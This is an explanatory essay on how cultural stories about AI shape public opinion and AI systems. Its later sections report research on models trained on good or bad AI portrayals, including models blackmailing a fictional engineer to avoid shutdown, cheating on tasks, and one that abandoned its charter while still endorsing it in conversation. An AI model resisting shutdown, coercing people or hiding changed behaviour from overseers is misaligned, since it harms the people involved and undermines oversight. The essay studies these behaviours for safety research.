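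The Cambridge project on AI narratives also covered the Middle East and North Africa. Dihal and Cave wrote the chapter on the region in *Imagining AI* with Tomasz Hollanek of Cambridge and Nagla Rizk and Nadine Weheba of the American University in Cairo. The region has some of the oldest material on the subject. The *One Thousand and One Nights* includes a brass horseman who turns to point the way to a lost city, and in 1206 the engineer al-Jazari described machines in human form that poured drinks or offered a towel. The book is about what happens when local stories like these meet imported ones. Its publisher's description says that Hollywood dominates ideas of AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond", so a student in Cairo has probably seen American robots more often than these older machines.

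Gulf governments have also promoted their own story about AI, as part of an economy that relies less on oil. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI, and Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia. This publicity may have influenced public opinion more than beliefs about jinn have.

People in the region are generally positive about AI but have some worries. Hampson and colleagues report that three-quarters of people there and in the rest of Africa trust AI, because they expect it to improve access to health care, banks and public services. In the GlobeScan survey, 30% of young Saudis called AI's dangers very serious, as did 27% of young people in Türkiye, 25% in Egypt and 20% in Morocco. All four figures are higher than those for France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Italy. Traditions about the jinn or the Dajjal could have pushed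 opinion either way, but there is no evidence in the surveys that respondents had them in mind.

### Money, trust, familiarity and survey habits

Economic experience explains much of the pattern in the Public First poll. Someone whose parents had no electricity and who now pays bills by phone has reason to expect good things from new technology. A well-paid office worker in Toronto whom a chatbot might replace has more to lose. Incomes have multiplied within living memory in China, Vietnam and South Korea. South Korea matters most here because it is now rich, so its low level of concern can't come from poverty. It could easily come from having watched technology make the country rich.

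Economic growth explains fear less well. The Indian and Indonesian economies have grown quickly for decades, but young Indians and Indonesians are near the top of GlobeScan's list. Italy's economy has barely grown since 2000, and young Italians are near the bottom. Growth seems to give people hope about what AI will bring without persuading them that AI is safe.

Trust in government has similar limits as an explanation. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Within countries, people who were more enthusiastic about AI also tended to trust their government more to regulate it. But in Singapore, Indonesia and India, where trust in government is high, 30% to 40% of young people still call AI's dangers very serious. It is also unclear whether trust leads to enthusiasm, since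 people who already like AI may expect it to need little regulation.

This sort of trust also depends on who is in power. In the United States in 2025, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. If trust helps to explain national differences, an election could shrink or widen them even if the stories people hear stayed the same.

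Within a country, people who know more about AI tend to like it more. Poushter and colleagues report that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, against 19% of those who had heard a little. But Americans are less hopeful about AI than Indians, even though about half of Americans had heard a lot about it and only 14% of Indians had. Some other factor must differ between the two countries, and tradition is one candidate, along with money and politics.

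Countries rank differently on use of AI at work than on awareness of it. In a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI warns that such online surveys over-represent young, urban and educated people in poorer countries, but the survey's researchers say the national differences remain after they adjust for age and education. Other data in the AI Index, which cover whole populations rather than only employees who answer online surveys, show more use of AI in richer countries.

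People in different countries also use survey scales differently. In a 1995 study, Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of a scale more often than American students did, and the ends less often. "Very serious" is at the end of GlobeScan's scale. Suppose half of young people in the United States and half in China think AI's dangers are serious. If four in five of those Americans but only one in four of those Chinese answer "very serious", and the rest answer "somewhat serious", the survey results would be 40% and about 13%, which match the actual results. A difference that large in how people use the scale could produce the whole gap without any difference in fear, though there is no evidence that it did.

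GlobeScan asked the same question about other global problems, so an analyst could check whether young Chinese people rank AI below pollution or war, and compare that with the American ranking. A general reluctance to say "very" would affect every item about equally, so it would have little effect on the rankings.

Japan's low agreement with Ipsos's statements may have a similar cause, since people who avoid strong opinions will agree neither that AI is exciting nor that it is frightening. Wording also affects the results. Pew found in 2025 that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, while the survey Stanford HAI cites for the same year put trust in the American government at 31%. This 13-point gap is as large as many of the gaps between countries that commentators attribute to culture.

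Habits in answering surveys can't explain all of these differences. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll, people in 142 countries said whether they thought AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The question had only two main answers, so respondents had no end of a scale to avoid. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported that 11% of people in East Asia expected mostly harm, compared with 43% in Europe, 47% in North America and 49% in Latin America. South Korea's figure in the Pew survey and China's in the GlobeScan survey are consistent with this. East Asians do seem to worry less about AI than most other people, and to have done so even before ChatGPT.

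This is the best support in the polls for Song, who traces Chinese calm about AI to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. But it supports a difference between East Asia and other places, including Latin America, rather than between the West and everyone else. Singapore's results make even that claim harder to defend. About three-quarters of its citizens are ethnically Chinese, and many follow the religions Song describes, yet 30% of its young people call AI's dangers very serious, more than twice the share in China and the same as in Britain. Singaporeans also do much of their reading and viewing in English. English-language stories may have made them more afraid, or Chinese tradition may not be the reason people in China are calm. A poll that asks each person a few questions about AI can't separate these explanations.

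## Experiments on whether culture, religion and stories change people's judgements

Experiments can separate explanations that polls can't, because researchers randomly assign people to read different stories or headlines. Since they can't randomly assign people to grow up in Beijing or in a Baptist family, research on culture mostly compares people who already differ. The true experiments test smaller things, such as a label, a few headlines or a reminder of God.

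### Control over AI and connection with it

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, start from a theory in cultural psychology. According to this theory, European Americans tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them, and African Americans combine the two views. The researchers expected people to apply the same views to machines.

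In a first check of the theory, 373 people chose among seven pictures of a person and an environment with arrows of different sizes between them. A score of 1 meant that the environment should strongly influence the person, and 7 meant that the person should strongly influence the environment. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six imaginary systems, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered animals. They rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it, and then chose between nine pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI. These are the ratings and four of the nine choices:

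| | European American | African American | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Prefer an AI that deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

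Some of these differences are very large. Group membership accounted for 33% of the variation in the nine choices combined, 17% in connection and 5% in control. The Chinese average for connection is further from the middle of the scale than the European American average, so a habit of choosing the middle can't explain that difference.

This is better evidence for Song's view than most of the polls are. About half of the Chinese participants preferred an AI that sets the terms of its dealings with people, which is close to what proponents of the existential-risk view warn against. But the groups differed least on control, the rating most relevant to that view. The Chinese participants still thought control was fairly important, and the two American groups did not differ reliably on it.

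Ge and colleagues asked people about an ideal AI, not about how dangerous AI is, and all six of their imaginary systems were helpful. Someone could want an affectionate machine at home and still think a superintelligence might kill everyone.

The researchers randomly assigned only which system each person read about. The Chinese participants were on average almost nine years younger than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The differences in the groups' answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but they accept that other differences between the samples could explain the results. The Chinese participants answered in Chinese and the European Americans in English, so a word such as "autonomy" may not have meant quite the same thing to both groups.

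### Reminders of God

Religion is easier to study by experiment, because a researcher can remind some people of God and not others. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight such experiments with 2,462 people in total. They preregistered all eight, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants considered recommendations from people and from AI on matters such as food, entertainment, investment funds and dental treatment.

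People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendations. Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. They also found support in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisors, programs that give financial advice.

This effect almost disappeared when other researchers repeated five of the experiments. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed and gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four experiments. Even with a correlation of 0.03, the reminder of God would explain less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers. If the effect were real, religion could make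 people more trusting of AI whatever its scriptures say about powerful minds.

In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) report their replications and call the evidence "less compelling" than the original paper claimed. They repeated only the online experiments, and say they cannot tell why the effects did not reappear. Karataş and Cutright (2024) argue in *Reply to Moore et al* that the effect depends on how well participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after the replications failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

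Two newer surveys measured people's religion instead of trying to change their thoughts. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) asked 695 Americans how religious they were and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. The more religious participants sought it more often, although church leaders have warned against treating AI as an oracle. The correlations were 0.21 and 0.27 for how religious people said they were, and 0.31 and 0.33 for how often they prayed and attended services. These correlations are modest, but they remained after adjustment for age, education, income and politics.

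The main reason seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often in general. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for how often people consulted 13 other, non-religious sources, the link with religious practice shrank by about 81% in the first survey and 66% in the second. Religious people were also more likely to call chatbots trusted moral authorities, though in the second survey this difference was no longer reliable after the same adjustments. Well over half of the participants were Christians and only eight were Muslims, so the results describe American Christians much better than religious people in general.

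AI may also influence religion. In an experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people were randomly assigned to read about three advances in either AI or other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. A survey that finds a link between faith and opinions of AI therefore doesn't show that faith came first.

None of this research measured fear of AI. A person might ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother and still believe that later AI systems will destroy the world.

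### Killer robots and dystopian fiction

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the common suspicion that science fiction makes people afraid of intelligent machines. For a 2018 paper, which they describe in Good Authority, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons say the phrase exploits fears from films.

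Young and Carpenter tested whether the phrase "killer robots" increased opposition to the weapons, and found that it didn't. They also asked all participants which science-fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. Reminding people of the films beforehand made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that support for a campaign against the weapons did not depend on whether its name included "killer robots".

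People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and reminding them of the films increased their opposition further. The first finding is only a correlation, and people who already distrust machines may choose to watch films about machines that kill. The second comes from an experiment, but it applies to a small group of enthusiasts. When participants explained their opposition in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

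These results count against the idea that a frightening phrase can easily manipulate the public, but they are much weaker evidence about the influence of stories over a lifetime. Almost every adult in the sample had probably heard of the Terminator before the survey, including those who read the neutral wording, so the experiment could measure only the effect of one more reminder. Measuring the effect of the original story would require Americans who had never heard a story about killer robots, and there are very few of them.

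In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce people's trust in politics, although many critics of the genre had assumed they would. Similarly, a film in which machines take over might make viewers more willing to excuse sabotage of a data centre without changing their estimates of the danger from AI.

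### Headlines and campaign messages

Khlaaf and others worry that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

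The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group worried more about present harms than existential ones. The experiments show that a very short story about catastrophe can change how people judge AI, at least for a few minutes.

These results are also evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry. But a survey experiment can't test whether talk of extinction crowds other harms out of legislation, where attention is scarcer.

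Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which dangers of AI would move people to act. They work mostly for organisations that want stronger policies on AI, and believe extinction is a real possibility. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each time, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition.

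Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested whether these general findings from psychology explain reactions to AI.

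The result counts against critics' view that the idea of extinction by AI is persuasive because of Western religion and cinema. Americans have heard more sermons on Revelation and seen more robot films than almost anyone, yet this theme moved them least. A critic could reply that the idea persuades a small group of engineers and philanthropists and has never needed to persuade the public. That may be true, but the explanation would then have to be something particular to that group, since the public has been exposed to the same sermons and films.

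The method also limits what the ranking means. Participants compared the messages with each other, so a theme could come last even if people found it convincing. They said what would make them act, but nobody observed whether they did. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the whole theme's score. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality did much worse than the other two.

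### An evening at Harvard

The studies described so far used a sentence or a few headlines. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard spent about an hour on the existential-risk view, and many of them answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took about 13 minutes to summarise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

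About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. In the main question, the researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely without interference.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
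| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Mean confidence in the probability given (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers recorded the midpoint of each range. The median could therefore only stay the same or jump to another midpoint, and here it jumped 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

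Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show a trend among experts, but one would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to some of the audience and familiar to the rest.

The 70% figure is a poor guide to public opinion, because the respondents chose to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 82% of them already knew at least a moderate amount about the subject. Their median answer was 50% before anyone spoke. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question was 5%, but the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded. The 96% figure is just as unrepresentative.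 In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about global priority, and in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

The change during the evening is more interesting than the final figures, but there was no control group. People who answer the same question twice within about an hour may change their answer because they have thought about it more or can guess what the speaker hopes to see. Anonymous voting reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it. The organisers could easily have dealt with both by randomly assigning half the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only afterwards. Nobody followed up with the audience later, so the effect might have worn off by the next morning.

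Soares also has a stake in the result. He wrote the book, gave the talk and helped to write the report on whether the talk worked, and his institute campaigns for the policy the book recommends. Kestin, the other author, ran the discussion. They openly acknowledge the selected audience, the single speaker and the possible social pressure. Still, the summary gives only the medians, and an independent researcher might have included the rise in the mean.

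Even with a control group, the event could not have shown whether a story or an argument persuaded people, because the audience heard reasons, examples, objections and replies together. To separate the effect of the story from that of the argument, researchers would have to give one group the premises without the imagery and another a vivid story that leaves out the premises.

### The missing experiment

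None of these studies gave people a non-Western story about a powerful mind and then measured how dangerous they thought AI was. Such an experiment would directly test the critics' second claim, that different stories lead people to judge AI differently.

The obvious design would give one group *Frankenstein* and another a story about helpful spirits. This would be a mistake, because the stories differ in plot as well as in origin. If the second group was calmer, the reason might be the happy ending. A better experiment would vary the plot and the setting separately, and the legend of the mechanical relic guards could supply the material:

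| | The guards go on killing after the king dies | The guards let the right visitor in and fall still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ancient India | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Medieval Germany | Version 3 | Version 4 |

A control group would read a story of the same length with no powerful mind in it. Researchers would randomly assign the versions within each of several countries, such as the United States, India, Nigeria and Singapore, and check the translations by having someone else translate them back.

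Participants would then have to answer separate questions about things that most polls combine. They would estimate the probability that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, as an exact number, not a range. They would also say how bad that would be, who should be held responsible and whether governments should stop the development of superintelligence. The first two answers would show whether a story had changed how likely people thought a catastrophe was or how bad they thought it would be, which Song's argument does not settle. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

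The experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 2,000 in each country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. If the standard deviation of people's estimates is around 30 percentage points, that difference would be 6 points, about the size of the average change at Harvard.

If people who read about the killing guards gave higher estimates wherever the story was set, the plot would matter, but not its cultural origin. Critics should then compare kinds of story instead of civilisations. If the Indian setting lowered people's estimates even when the guards killed, origin would matter by itself. If each setting had more effect on people who grew up with similar stories, that would be the best evidence yet that tradition influences how people judge AI.

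A page of text might still be too weak to change people's judgements. The psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues showed one group a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, showed a control group a different film, and questioned people at two points in time. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanoid robots are. Researchers could do the same with a film or television series based on the *Ramayana* or *Journey to the West*, as long as the control film was equally exciting.

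Researchers could also run an experiment in Singapore, where many people are fluent in both English and Mandarin, by randomly assigning the language each person reads and answers in. Some psychologists think that people with two cultures switch between them depending on the situation, as Ge and colleagues suggest African Americans do. If so, people assigned Mandarin should fear AI less than people assigned English. The failed replications of the God experiments are a reason to be cautious about such subtle cues and to plan for a large sample.

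Neither design would reproduce the effect of growing up with a story. A change to a school syllabus might come closer. If a government introduced a set of traditional stories in some districts a few years before others, and chose the first districts at random, researchers could compare the pupils as adults. The results would take at least a decade, which may be too late to be useful if Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about the danger.

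## Experiments on whether stories about AI change AI systems

Experiments on language models can be more tightly controlled than experiments on people, because developers choose almost everything a model is trained on. They can train two models on data that differs only in its stories about AI, then compare how the models behave. If stories of rebellious machines make AI systems more likely to rebel, a culture that tells many such stories could help cause the rebellion it fears.

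### How a story could affect a machine

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. To continue a scene from a novel, it has to predict what a given kind of character would do next. This stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises one theory of these stages, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them.

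Post-training can't cover every situation. Suppose an assistant whose post-training covered only conversations gets control of a company's email and finds a plan to replace it. It may then fall back on behaving like the AIs in its training text. In fiction, AIs often fight back when people try to switch them off. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

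Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the worry well known in his post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025, as TurnTrout), where he warns against "creating evil AI because some folks worried that AI would be evil". He told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

Anthropic found some early evidence that training an AI on text about AI can change how it behaves. In a 2025 experiment, its researchers trained one version of Claude on invented articles saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on articles saying that it never does. The first version cheated more. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that even simple post-training then removed most of the difference.

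### Training models on good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that covered pretraining itself. They compared four English-language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes them far smaller than leading commercial systems. Each model read about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web:

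- One read ordinary text.
- One read text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the total.
- One read ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs misbehave.
- One read ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

Other language models wrote the artificial documents, which included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries. One per cent is over five billion tokens, or roughly the length of 40,000 novels.

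The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. 2,671 of the questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the artificial documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

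The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The last column shows results after the researchers post-trained all four models in the same way and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
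| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good documents had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. The evidence about bad documents is much weaker. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so 51% may mean only that the model had no consistent preference. After post-training, the model trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

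Timing also mattered. When the researchers added negative portrayals of AI only in the last billion tokens before post-training, the model gave misaligned answers to almost three-quarters of the article questions. After post-training it still did so 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. So negative portrayals can do lasting harm, at least if a model is trained on many of them late in its training.

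These experiments do not isolate the effect of fiction. The keyword filter removed texts that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also those that mentioned OpenAI or machine-learning terms. Tice and colleagues did test stories alone as a source of good behaviour. One set contained 5,219 out-of-copyright works rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous invented being. Neither set worked nearly as well as the main documents. The researchers offer several possible reasons: much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, the main documents were much closer to the test questions, and small models may not be able to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous choice.

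The test also only has models pick answers to short questions, which isn't the same as acting over hours with real tools. These models are too weak to do that. A model can get a low score without being trained on good documents. Without any special instructions, the model trained on them scored 13% after post-training, while OLMo 3, an openly available model of about the same size that wasn't trained on them, scored 15%.

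### Anthropic's blackmail test

The best-known case of an AI behaving like a film villain comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of models from several companies. In simulated offices, some models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. One model found emails about an affair, wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was "an ethical gray area", and then went ahead with it. At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behaviour outside tests.

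Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, did not fully cover situations in which models act on their own. On their account, Claude treated such a situation as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. Part of the evidence comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which the model misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The effect of the safety training seems to have depended partly on the name.

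Training models on artificial documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only difficult conversations with users. In one experiment, adding about 12,000 stories in which the AI sets boundaries, handles criticism and stays calm to the other documents lowered the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

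Stories helped in Anthropic's experiments but did little in those of Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are more capable, and its writers described the character's reasons as well as its actions, but nobody has tested which difference matters. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the emphasis on mental health was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

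The remedy's success doesn't show that science fiction caused the problem. To show that, Anthropic would have to train the same model without the fiction and repeat the test. Anthropic also reduced misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1% without using stories about AIs, by training Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which suggests that the gap in training mattered more than whatever filled it.

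Public accounts were less careful. The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and wrote that Claude had done "what the stories said it would do". On 3 October, Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause. It added that later models, some of which scored zero on the test, may have been trained on text about the test.

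*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) offers another explanation for the blackmail. It suggests that developers reward models both for pleasing users and for being suspicious of them, and that this conflict leads to coercion when someone threatens to shut the model down. The title refers to Arthur C. Clarke's explanation that HAL 9000 killed its crew because it had contradictory orders. If this is right, a model trained without any science fiction could still resort to blackmail.

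Stories of rebellion also fit some newer failures poorly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes cases of models assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers, neither of which is a common plot in films about robots.

### What later training can undo

A commercial model goes through much more training after it has been trained on stories about AI. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, so that the models' earlier training data would not affect the result. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow a fair charter, even when a cheaper crew is available. They then gave it 8,192 examples of the task in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair and cheapest choices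 later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the process but changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, it explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so anyone who only talked to it would have missed the change.

When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, the documents had little effect on a smaller model's choices. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew. In March 2026, OpenAI similarly reported that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when developers train a model to reason.

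Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits survived reinforcement learning, probably because its experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Leading developers also use a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards success at tasks such as coding. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop such training from teaching models to cheat, so good stories offer the least protection against the danger that worries Christiano most.

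### Human characters and religious images

Removing every story about AI from a model's training data would still leave plenty of bad examples in stories about humans. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans. In 100 of them, a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after somebody insults them, much as the creature in *Frankenstein* turns violent after people mistreat him. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite.

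The model picked up more from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit. If this also holds for pretraining, the Terminator may be a less harmful example than HAL. Before HAL starts killing the crew, he is polite, speaks well and works for them, much as an AI assistant would.

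Language models also draw on older myths. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations in which a user coaxed a model into discussing its supposed consciousness and AI's possible role in the fate of the cosmos. The model used many myths, metaphors and esoteric ideas, which the paper traces to likely ancient and modern sources. The paper also identifies present-day online communities that use similar images. A model can therefore pick up a religious idea from scripture or from people online who already apply it to AI.

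The conversations show what a model can write when encouraged, not what it believes or would do if someone tried to switch it off. With different prompts, the same model might have condemned idolatry. Two conversations also can't show how often such images appear in ordinary use.

### Whether warnings make AI more dangerous

If portrayals of bad AIs make models worse, people who warn about AI may be adding to the danger. AI Futures Project, which published a detailed scenario of an AI takeover, has often heard this objection. It replies that one more story makes little difference and that post-training matters far more than any text on the internet. It also says that developers can leave harmful documents out of the training data and, if bad stories do make bad AIs, write a million good ones.

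The first reply works for a single author but less well for a whole literature, because many small influences can add up. A later experiment by Tice and colleagues gives the others some support. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned answers, and adding good documents reduced them much further. The additions lowered average scores on general tests by only two to four percentage points, and they worked even when the researchers made them just at the end of pretraining. Filtering is harder because it can also throw away useful text.

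The good documents also depended on the warnings. The researchers took their test situations from articles, podcasts and essays about dangerous AI, including AI Futures Project's own scenario. In many of the documents, the AI considers doing something harmful but decides against it. If nobody had written about how an AI might deceive its developers, the researchers would have had far less material for showing a model how to refuse. The public and governments would also have known less about the risk.

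Most of the responsibility lies with developers, because they choose their models' training data, while novelists can't remove their books from every training set. Still, safety researchers could reasonably keep some material out of training data, such as detailed descriptions of how they monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use these to work out when it isn't being monitored.

### Stories from other traditions

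None of these experiments tested stories from a non-Western tradition. Laukkonen and colleagues came closest by giving GPT-4o Buddhist instructions, but they changed only the prompt, not the model's training.

Researchers could fill this gap with Tice and colleagues' method, by training otherwise identical models on stories with the same plots but settings from different traditions. Comparing existing Chinese and American models wouldn't fill it, because they also differ in their post-training, their size and the rules their developers follow. Training one of Tice and colleagues' models from scratch costs about $35,000, and adding the stories at the end of an existing model's training would cost much less. Stories alone had little effect on their small models, so a larger one would be a better choice.

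The choice of stories would matter as much as their origin. The jinn who work for Solomon are closer to an AI assistant than the Dajjal is, so *Story Imprinting* suggests that a model would learn more from stories about them. But these jinn keep working only because they think Solomon is watching, and developers don't want a model to learn to work only when it thinks it is being watched.
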